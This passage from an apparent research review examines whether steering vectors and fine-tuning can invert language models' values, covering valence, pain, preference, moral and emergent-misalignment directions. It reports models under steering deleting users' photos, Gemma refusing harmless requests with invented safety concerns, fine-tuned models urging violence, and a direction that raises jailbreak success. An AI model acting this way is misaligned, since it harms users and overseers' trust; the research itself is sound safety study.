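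Five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested had this effect, but it was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. They also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed sign, as it should. When they combined the two questions, in all seven models valence had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions. But the effect in Qwen3-32B came entirely from the "avoid" question, and the effect in Gemma-3-27B shrank again at the largest doses. Berg and Kaiser also tested directions for meaningful but unemotional contrasts, such as indoor against outdoor. In the five models with a clear effect, these directions moved choices less than valence did, which is more convincing than a comparison with random directions alone.

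Negative steering while rebuilding the cache could turn the model against a zone that it had described in pleasant words. This reversed how the model represented the zone, but it did not reverse the model's values, because the model still moved towards what it represented as good and away from what it represented as bad. If steering had inverted that relationship, the model would have sought out the zone marked as unpleasant. The zones also had no value to begin with, so the experiment created a new preference, which is easier than overturning an existing one.

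Berg and Kaiser traced how valence comes to affect a model's choices during training. The valence direction hardly changed after pretraining, with cosine similarities close to 1 between stages. But valence had almost no effect on the pretrained model's choices. The effect was still small after training on example answers and arose mainly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Making a model pursue what it represents as bad would require reversing this learned connection between valence and choice, whereas subtracting the valence direction only changes the connection's input.

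It is also unclear whose state the direction represents. When the transcripts described visits by a person called Maya, steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The model also predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would share the preference. The direction seems to represent mostly how good or bad the place is, which would matter to anyone choosing, and less the model's own mood.

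In a last experiment, OLMo could call a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% for random directions. When OLMo could switch on positive steering at full strength, it did so in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% when the experiment had imposed no steering. So a model under negative steering still acts to get rid of a bad state, as it would if its aims were intact.

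### Being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, "value" has a narrower meaning: the reward a system can expect from its current position. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like this in Qwen3-8B. They used transcripts of a game in which the player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the word that satisfied the rule from the average activation after that word. The resulting direction is roughly the difference between having succeeded and not having succeeded yet.

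Steering along this direction changed the model's confidence. With a negative push, Qwen rated its solutions to competition mathematics problems as less likely to be right and backtracked more often, with phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me reconsider". Its code became longer and full of rambling comments. A positive push had the opposite effects. In both cases the model kept trying to find right answers, but its assessment of how well it was doing changed.

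Jiang and colleagues also tested whether steering on the name of one option in the user's prompt would make the model pick that option. The model picked it about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when they steered in either direction along the main axis. Steering along a second axis, which contrasts the paragraph after the first positive feedback with the one before it, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They think this second axis encodes how good something is, while the main one tracks the assistant's confidence in its own work. Because the two axes came from slightly different comparisons in the same game, a researcher could easily reverse "value" without reversing the model's preferences.

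Training can still link a model's preferences to the confidence axis. After Jiang and colleagues used DPO to make models prefer a particular word, that word scored highest of the options on the confidence axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. Asking these models to use their favourite word in variable names made their code terser, as positive steering had.

### Pain and harmful choices

The results on pain come closest to a reversal. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. The difference in means gave a usable pain direction in all 25 models. Adding it to prompts about everyday actions, such as putting something in a drawer, produced vague discomfort at low strength. As the strength increased,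 the models produced statements of worthlessness and failure, then repetition or nonsense.

Subtracting the pain direction made the models write a mixture of calm, relaxed statements and concerned, alarmed ones, rather than happy ones. Tagliabue and colleagues had expected something like this, since pain has no clear opposite, and someone who isn't in pain may be relaxed or worried about something else.

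The more surprising results came from adding the pain direction while the model chose between two buttons. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models fine-tuned beforehand to stop denying that they have feelings. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model's first choice was the first option in each pair.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
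| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or the accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 13% | 3% |

The change from 0% to 94% looks like an inverted preference. The model was not simply broken, since it answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly under pain steering and 137 without it. It also wasn't choosing harm to escape, because the harmful buttons in the table offered no relief. When a button did promise relief with no downside, the steered model pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. This differs from OLMo's efforts to remove negative steering. Tagliabue and colleagues compare the lower rate to the passivity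 that inescapable pain can cause in animals.

However, their follow-up question counts strongly against inversion. They asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. A model with reversed values should swap the two answers, but the steered model never did. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions. Something about the harmful option made the model name it whichever question was asked, and Tagliabue and colleagues do not interpret its choices as a preference for harm. The last two rows of the table also count against inversion, since the model's honesty hardly changed. The effect also requires a particular steering strength. At half that strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended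 on which button came first.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, repeated part of the experiment and found that the order of the buttons also matters at the original dose. In an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, without the special fine-tuning, pain steering made the model delete the photos for relief in 92.1% of trials when that button came first and 15.8% when it came second. Much of that effect comes from the model's tendency to choose the first option. The comparison with the lamp holds up better. The same model deleted the photos in 80.2% of trials under pain and 29.2% under sadness. Ferrara used both orders equally often, so the rate under pain must have been at least 60% even in the less favourable order.

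Ferrara mainly asked whether a model can tell that someone is steering it towards pain. He added the pain direction while a model worked on a neutral task, then asked the model whether anything had changed and gave it five possible answers: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. The smaller Llama and Qwen models almost never named it more often than their own altered text would suggest. Removing the trained denial of feelings didn't help, and neither did keeping the steering on during the question. At about the steering strength that produces the harmful choices, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports.

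This doesn't contradict the button results, but it makes some interpretations of them less likely. Tagliabue and colleagues raise the worry that steering makes the model play a character in pain. We would expect such a character to mention the pain when asked. At higher doses the models did write in an anguished voice, but they did so whatever the subject. Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. At that point steering had changed the model's language in general, so its answers gave no particular information about its own state.

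A linear probe on the activations where the model began its report could still tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Ferrara also trained a LoRA adapter to report the injected state, which it did correctly on every held-out task. But this ability generalized poorly to directions outside the training set. A Qwen adapter trained on six directions named new ones at most 6% of the time when Ferrara used the wording from training, and it reported sadness as pain in every trial. With a first-person wording, it named anger in 51% of trials but sadness in only 17.5%. For now, developers can tell whether someone has pushed a model along one of these directions more reliably by measuring its activations than by asking it.

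## Can a model's preferences or moral judgements be reversed?

The valence experiments test whether a model's choices follow a given direction, while Gilg and colleagues used the choices to look for a direction that predicts them. If a model represents its preferences along a single direction, the second approach is probably the most direct way to find it.

### From choices to a preference vector

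Their 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. From Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of these tasks, they estimated a score, or utility, μ for each one. The estimate assumes that a task's appeal varies around μ from one occasion to the next, with spread s, and that the model takes whichever task appeals more at the time. The probability of choosing task i over task j is then

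P = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1, a utility gap of 1 gives the favoured task a 76% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 92%. Only gaps matter, so a utility of zero has no special meaning.

Gilg and colleagues then fitted the probe to activations at the token that closes the user's message. On unseen tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87. When they held out a whole topic, such as coding or fiction, the correlation was still 0.83. The figures for a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, were 0.94 and 0.87.

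The probe picks up more than a task's topic, though topic alone could predict choices fairly well if, for example, a model likes coding and dislikes crime. The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of a text, and this probe predicted the choices less well, especially on held-out topics. They also changed the original model's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the original probe's scores for cheese tasks moved with the model's choices, at a correlation of about 0.95. In a stricter version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, and the task that matched the sentence came first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

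The preference vector also controls choices, at least in Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues pushed the two tasks in opposite directions along this vector, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 at one extreme to about 0.99 at the other. The strongest push was only 6% of the length of a typical activation, and pushing equally hard along a random direction had no effect. The effect of the preference vector was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but a swing this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

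Whether preferences can be reversed may depend on the model. In a pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing from steering was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicts Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Steering up to 40 times harder didn't help much. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer with one direction, but ten pairs are too few to tell.

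The experimenter decides which task to push up and which to push down, so a move from 0.01 to 0.99 does not show that the model's values have been inverted. A model with inverted values would identify the harmful task by itself. To imitate that with this method, someone would have to label every option as good or bad and steer each one accordingly, so the inverted values would come from the labels.

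### The same direction under an evil persona

In the more informative experiment, Gilg and colleagues changed the model's persona. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, followed each request with an answer that fulfilled it, and applied the probe at the end of the answer. With the default assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. When they told Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive work disgusting, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher than harmless ones.

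| Measurement in Gemma-3-27B | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Score of harmful minus harmless tasks, preference probe | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The same difference, text-embedding probe | −3.23 | −1.01 |
| Evilness of open-ended answers without steering (lowest possible score 1) | 1.02 | 3.14 |
| Evilness with positive steering | 1.02 | 4.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests under the same positive steering | 45% | 95% |

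The text-embedding probe's score did not change sign on the same conversations, so the wording of the persona prompt doesn't fully explain the reversal. The preference vector seems to track whatever the current character favours. If it tracked a fixed set of good things, harmful tasks would have kept their low scores and the evil character would have chosen low-scoring tasks.

The steering results fit this reading. Positive steering makes the evil persona more evil, and negative steering pulls it back towards the ordinary assistant. The same positive steering leaves the assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale. Steering can also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, against its instructions, which suggests that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. Some of the rise in the persona's evilness comes from Gemma no longer refusing the role, rather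 than from the character becoming worse. In a sample conversation about what makes life meaningful, the unsteered model refused to play the character at all, and the cruel voice appeared only under steering.

The sign change appears clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrinks towards zero under the evil persona but does not reverse. The utilities provide broader support. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the assistant's probe, applied to the evil persona's activations, predicts them with a modest correlation of +0.24. In every pair among the seven personas, the probe had a similar advantage over the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The personas share some of the mechanism behind their preferences, but probes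 remain clearly biased towards the persona they were trained on.

A complete inversion would give a correlation near −1, but even an explicit instruction to love cruelty gives only −0.15. The resulting ranking is mostly unrelated to the assistant's, with a slight tilt towards its opposite. This makes sense, because most of the 6,000 tasks have no moral content, and a villainous persona has no particular reason to reverse a preference for algebra over data tables. The result suggests that the opposite of the assistant's values isn't a natural state for a model, however someone tries to produce it.

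### Negating the preference vector

Subtracting the preference vector everywhere should not produce a malicious assistant, because it shifts every option's projection by the same amount and so keeps the options in the same order. Gemma's behaviour supports this. At a strength of −5%, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. When asked how willing it was to help on a scale of 1 to 10, it answered 0. At +5%, it answered 12 and turned down some work as beneath it.

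Positive steering pushes the model to treat every request as one it favours, so it accepts requests it would normally reject. At 5%, it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Negative steering lowered compliance with harmless requests from 100% to 70%. It made the model reluctant and suspicious, but its answers were no more evil than before, contrary to what someone trying to invert its values would expect.

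Gilg and colleagues tested this more precisely by steering only part of a prompt. They wrote business documents that hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and matched versions without the problem. Negative steering on the corresponding passage of a harmless version made the model report ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 0% without steering and 2% with steering on a neutral passage of similar length. The steered model treated an innocent detail as wrong and objected to it as a conscientious assistant would. This resembles the result with the meaningless zones.

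Reflection would be the more promising way to reverse a ranking, but it can only work if the model's choices depend on the projection onto the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues ablated this vector from every token in Gemma, 98% to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering works best. So reversing the component would probably leave most choices unchanged too.

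The model may have other ways to represent its preferences. Gilg and colleagues found some evidence for this by removing the preference vector from stored activations and training a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted utilities on familiar kinds of task almost as well as before, but it generalised poorly to new topics. They conclude that the preference vector is the main direction that works across topics, and that other directions are tied to particular subjects. A model with all of these directions can choose as usual when one is removed, but a strong artificial signal along the main direction may still outweigh the others.

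The ablation result is odd because removing random directions changed more choices than removing the preference vector did. With random directions removed, agreement with the original choices was between 75% and 96%. A random direction normally holds only a tiny part of an activation, so removing it should have had less effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that random directions overlap with ones the model uses, but it isn't clear why they would overlap more than a direction fitted to the model's preferences.

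In a related test, they replaced the whole activation at the token that closes the user's message with a copy from a prompt that listed the two tasks in the opposite order. This flipped Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. Single-layer patches worked best in a band of layers after those where steering works, which suggests that the model's choice is settled at this token shortly before it begins to answer. The activation partly encodes the position of the chosen task, since copying it into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still flipped 31% of choices. A flipped choice can therefore reflect a change in position rather than preference.

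Training can also give a model new preferences without flipping the old direction. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist that picked the harmful task 78% of the time and lost almost none of its general ability. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, so the sadist seems to have acquired a largely separate set of preferences. The correlation should have been strongly negative if the model had kept the assistant's evaluations and learned to choose whatever scored lowest, and clearly positive if it had put its new favourites at the high end of the old direction, as the evil persona seems to do in Gemma. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe carried over fairly well to 11 characters fine-tuned into the weights, including one with hidden malice. The difference may come from the size of the model, the training or the character,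 but these experiments can't separate them.

### Reflecting the moral direction

Researchers have tried reflection directly on moral judgements, which concern what a model calls right or wrong rather than what it would prefer to do. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) first asked whether models keep moral value separate from other kinds of "good". They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very moral to very immoral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set mentioned objects at four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

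People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water, although that sentence contains a planted error. Its price estimates for objects also correlated much more strongly with the morality of the scene (0.73) than with actual prices (about 0.3).

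Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement. It is common in open models but far from universal. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none in their ratings, and their price estimates correlated with real prices at 0.95 and 0.94. Where entanglement occurs, immoral content lowers the grammar and price ratings, but grammar and price hardly affect the moral ratings.

To test whether the overlap influences the model's answers, they built a moral direction by difference in means from 48 sentences about very good actions and 48 about very bad ones. Plain ablation of this direction didn't reliably change even the moral ratings. They therefore used reflection instead, at one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B this had three effects:

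- The correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones fell from 0.92 to 0.68.
- The correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.
- Its grammar ratings came closer to human ones.

The intervention did not affect ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, so it had not simply damaged the model's ability to rate things. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B gave similar results.

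Reflection changed the model's moral judgements more than ablation did, but it did not reverse them. Inverted judgements would have a correlation near −0.92 with human ratings, whereas the model's correlation was 0.68, so it still mostly agreed with people about what is right and wrong. Its price estimates also became more accurate, which suggests that reflection brought the moral influence on prices close to zero rather than fully reversing it. With a full reversal, the model would have overpriced objects at crime scenes as badly as it had underpriced them before, and its accuracy should not have improved.

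Reversing one component of a value can remove the value instead of inverting it. Suppose a moral signal has a total strength of 10, with 5 along the direction that the researcher found and 5 spread over other directions and later layers. Ablation removes the first 5 and leaves the other 5, which may be enough for the model to answer as usual. Reflection turns the first +5 into −5, which cancels the rest and leaves zero. Reflection makes the total negative only when the direction carries more than half of the signal. This is a simplification, since networks don't just add up such parts, but it would explain why Cho and colleagues needed reflection to see any reliable effect and still got a weaker morality instead of an opposite one. They suggest that models may represent morality too strongly or redundantly for plain ablation to work, but say they are not certain.

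Reversing one value alone is also difficult because the sign of its entanglement with another value can change from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between sentences' moral and economic projections was 0.37 at layer 9, early in the network, but −0.80 at layer 17, in the middle.

### Goodness, truth and agreement

If kinds of value overlap this much, a single axis might underlie them all. The best evidence comes from Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supports or opposes 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The direction along which the model's activations varied most accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and projections onto it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

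The same axis appeared in tasks that have little to do with values. Projections of words such as "gain" and "loss" onto it correlated at 0.96 with their projections onto a separately derived pleasantness axis. For statements about alphabetical order, the correlation with a separately derived truth axis was 0.995. Steering along the original axis changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight models and conclude that models represent "good" and "true" on a shared scale.

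Steering a model along this axis changes its stated position. In essays on disputed claims, steering moved Qwen from opposition to support, and its arguments changed along with its conclusion. Steering also changed its position on plain facts. When steered strongly enough, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by asserting that "i" comes before "h". The arguments in the essays also became less sound: 66.7% were sound under the strongest steering towards opposition, and 36.7% under the strongest steering towards support.

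Pushing the model along this axis makes it more likely to oppose whatever statement comes next. This doesn't invert its values, for much the same reason as with the preference vector. The model would oppose "abortion should be legal" and, if pushed hard enough, "abortion should be illegal" too, whereas a model with reversed values would switch sides on both. The axis seems to represent agreement with a statement, whatever its content, which the model needs in order to give any judgement.

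*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. In all 14 models it tested, adding a single "stance" direction shifted moral and non-moral judgements alike. A second direction represents whether something is a moral matter. Adding it made moral words 6 to 39 percentage points more likely when the model completed a phrase like "this is a matter of". But in prompts that asked for an evaluation without mentioning a standard, it lowered the model's rating of every kind of content, not only moral content, possibly because moral content in the test pairs tended to be negative.

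Researchers have also found more than one direction within moral reasoning. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports separate directions for reasoning from rules and reasoning from consequences in a Qwen model. Steering along one of them shifted the model's answer scores by 1.7 on average, against 0.6 to 0.8 for two random directions, so a good part of the shift could come from disturbing the model in any direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that positive and negative steering moved choices in moral scenarios in opposite directions. Yet accuracy on a general test of moral judgement stayed high across the range of steering strengths for one of its vectors, which concerns relationships, so steering can apparently change a model's choices in particular cases without broadly changing its moral judgement.

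### A vector for each value

The clearest case against a single good-to-bad axis comes from work on Schwartz's ten basic values. Schwartz's theory places them on a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism side by side and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. If one axis underlay all ten, a model's vectors for them should fall roughly on a line.

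Han and colleagues built their vectors from answers to 26,334 real user queries. The main pattern among the vectors was closer to a circle. In the part that the unprompted and instructed vectors share, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten values, and related values lay near one another. Adding a value's vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's score for that value on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points for the unprompted vectors and 2.44 for the instructed ones.

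The unprompted and instructed vectors differ in content as well as strength. After Han and colleagues removed the part the two share, the unprompted remainder raised scores by only 0.23, while the instructed remainder raised them by 1.31. The unprompted remainder mostly made the wording more varied. The instructed remainder pointed in a similar direction for all ten values and seemed to represent compliance with instructions in general. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction common to these ten remainders raised the success rate of one set of attacks on its safeguards from 13.3% to 97.2%. Subtracting an instructed "benevolence" vector may therefore reduce a model's obedience along with its benevolence, and the loss of obedience could easily be mistaken for a loss of benevolence.

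A circle also suggests a way to invert a value, because every value on it has an opposite. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow the theory, using a finer set of 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The theory predicts that the vectors for two values k steps apart have a similarity of cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. When the vectors were computed by difference in means, the actual similarities in a pretrained Qwen3.5-9B had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these predictions. The correlation was only 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use.

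Steering towards one value also tended to raise compatible values and lower conflicting ones. These decreases are relative, because Abootorabi and colleagues first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average response. They also subtracted the mean of all 20 vectors before comparing directions, which makes some pairs point away from each other regardless of what the model represents. The method of finding the vectors mattered even more than the choice of model. Vectors trained directly to produce a behaviour raised the target value about as well as difference-in-means vectors, but their geometry had almost no relation to the theory. Two vectors for "security" can therefore raise it about equally well but have quite different side effects on other values.

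Without such centring, vectors for conflicting values can point in similar directions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, compared ten value vectors in Llama-2-7B and found this for some conflicting values, such as security and self-direction. The result is surprising because their negative examples expressed the opposite of each value, in sentences matched for setting and structure. Subtracting the security vector would therefore also move the model away from self-direction. A plausible reason is that all the vectors share a component for text that takes a value seriously, so the negative end of each one partly represents not caring about the value.

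Jin and colleagues also developed a careful way to impose a value, called controlled value activation. A linear probe with weights w and bias b estimates the probability that an activation e expresses the value, and the method makes the smallest change that raises this probability to a chosen threshold P₀. The required distance along the value vector is

ε = (logit(P₀) − w·e − b) / ‖w‖,

where logit(P₀) = ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)). For a threshold of 0.9 the logit is about 2.2. If w·e + b is −1 and w has length 2, the activation has to move by 3.2/2 = 1.6. An activation already above the threshold stays where it is. Because the push adapts to each activation, the text suffers less than under a fixed one. Three human raters judged that the method had imposed the target value in 79% to 87% of answers, compared with 47% to 52% for ordinary steering, and they found nearly all of the answers fluent.

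The method can even override a position assigned by the prompt, though only for one value at a time. When Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates a value and then activated that value, the answers expressed it about as often as they did without the instruction. Inverting all of a model's values would require a separate intervention for each one, and the interventions would interfere with each other wherever their vectors overlap.

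Even a single push sharply lowers a model's general accuracy if it is applied to every question. Jin and colleagues use a separate classifier to limit the push to questions that involve the value. The average score on four MMLU subjects fell from 0.476 to 0.455 with the classifier and to 0.272 without it, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-option questions.

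## Can one direction make a model broadly misaligned, or restore it?

A value vector changes roughly one value at a time. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, fine-tuning on one narrow, harmful task worsens a model's behaviour on many topics. If a single direction causes this, adding it might invert a model's values wholesale, and removing it might restore them.

### From insecure code to bad advice

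In the first demonstration, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security vulnerabilities, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

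Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained the model on incorrect answers. The incorrect answers from any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

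Emergent misalignment is different from losing the ability to refuse. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. When Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice in *An Emergent Mirage*, the model began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its answers to harmful requests hardly changed. In the earlier terms, the training seems to affect the model's character more than the gate.

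Researchers usually measure the effect with a small set of open-ended questions, often eight, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

The rates vary widely. Insecure code is a weak dataset for open models. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight of them on it, the average rate on the eight questions was 0.00. Bad advice usually works better, and most later experiments use it.

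### A direction shared by several fine-tunes

In 2025, researchers looked for a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers were misaligned. They computed the direction by subtracting the fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the activations of the original chat model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

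Ablating misalignment directions made fine-tuned models less misaligned. The researchers tested this on a lighter medical fine-tune that gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Removing each layer's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 0%, and removing a single direction throughout the model lowered it to 1%. Removing that same single direction also lowered the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, with much larger adapters.

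One finding complicates these strong results. The researchers also trained the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which computes one number from each activation and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number, so in effect it learns its own steering vector. This vector also made the model misaligned, but its cosine similarity with the main misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

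The two vectors are more closely related than you would guess from this figure. Deleting the main direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, so the small overlap matters. Deleting it from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and deleting it at every layer by 98%. Steering with each vector separately also changed later layers in partly similar ways, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. Nearly perpendicular directions can lead to much the same behaviour because later layers mix them, as with the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

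The researchers also built a narrower direction from answers about gender, and steering with it made all the model's misaligned answers sexist. The directions for gender, medicine and finance had similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction. They may combine general misalignment with a topic, so the steering result isn't good evidence for a separate "sexism" direction.

A shared direction could still come from different mechanisms in each fine-tune. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this with three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If the rankings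 were random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to be in all three top fives.

They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

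Coherence did not fall. The heads clearly matter in the finance and sports models, but in the medical model the top five did only 10.6 points better than random heads. Misalignment never disappeared, so other components contribute to it. The test used only nine prompts. The example answers that defined all three directions came from the medical model, which may have made the fine-tunes look more alike than they are.

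### Where the direction stops working

The medical, financial and sports training examples have the same format, in which a user asks what to do and the model gives a bad recommendation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this shared format is why the directions are similar. On their account, the model generalises from its training data in the ordinary way and misbehaves most on prompts that resemble those data, rather than fine-tuning switching on a general evil persona.

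To test this, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the result from the best layer, so answers to single prompts are probably much less predictable. Still, the result shows that "broad" misalignment is uneven, and partly predictable before training starts.

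Format alone has a large effect on misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code that returned the same bad recommendations, and converted other datasets similarly. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average.

The directions also differ between datasets. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, even the same medical content in the two formats gave directions with a similarity of only 0.46.

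Because of the earlier result with the minimal adapter, low similarity doesn't prove that two directions do different things. The ablation test gives stronger evidence that they do. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%, possibly because the medical model's activations lay towards the aligned end of the code direction and ablation removed something that was suppressing misaligned answers. Trying to repair a model with a direction from the wrong fine-tune could therefore make it worse.

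Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. They compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil, this time on an unfiltered set of prompts. The average correlation with distance was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. OLMo's correlation was almost the same when it was fine-tuned (−0.65). A persona could also show more strongly in some contexts than in others, as people's habits do.

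Models can also misbehave without a general misalignment direction. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was acceptable in its context, such as choosing farm animals by sex. The models then applied the same pattern to people. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while the rate on the standard questions for emergent misalignment stayed at 2% or less. The directions for three such patterns were nearly perpendicular, and Bakman and colleagues conclude that the patterns share no single "evilness" vector.

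### Villains and the helpful assistant

Wang and colleagues instead searched for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. They steered with the 1,000 whose activity rose most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

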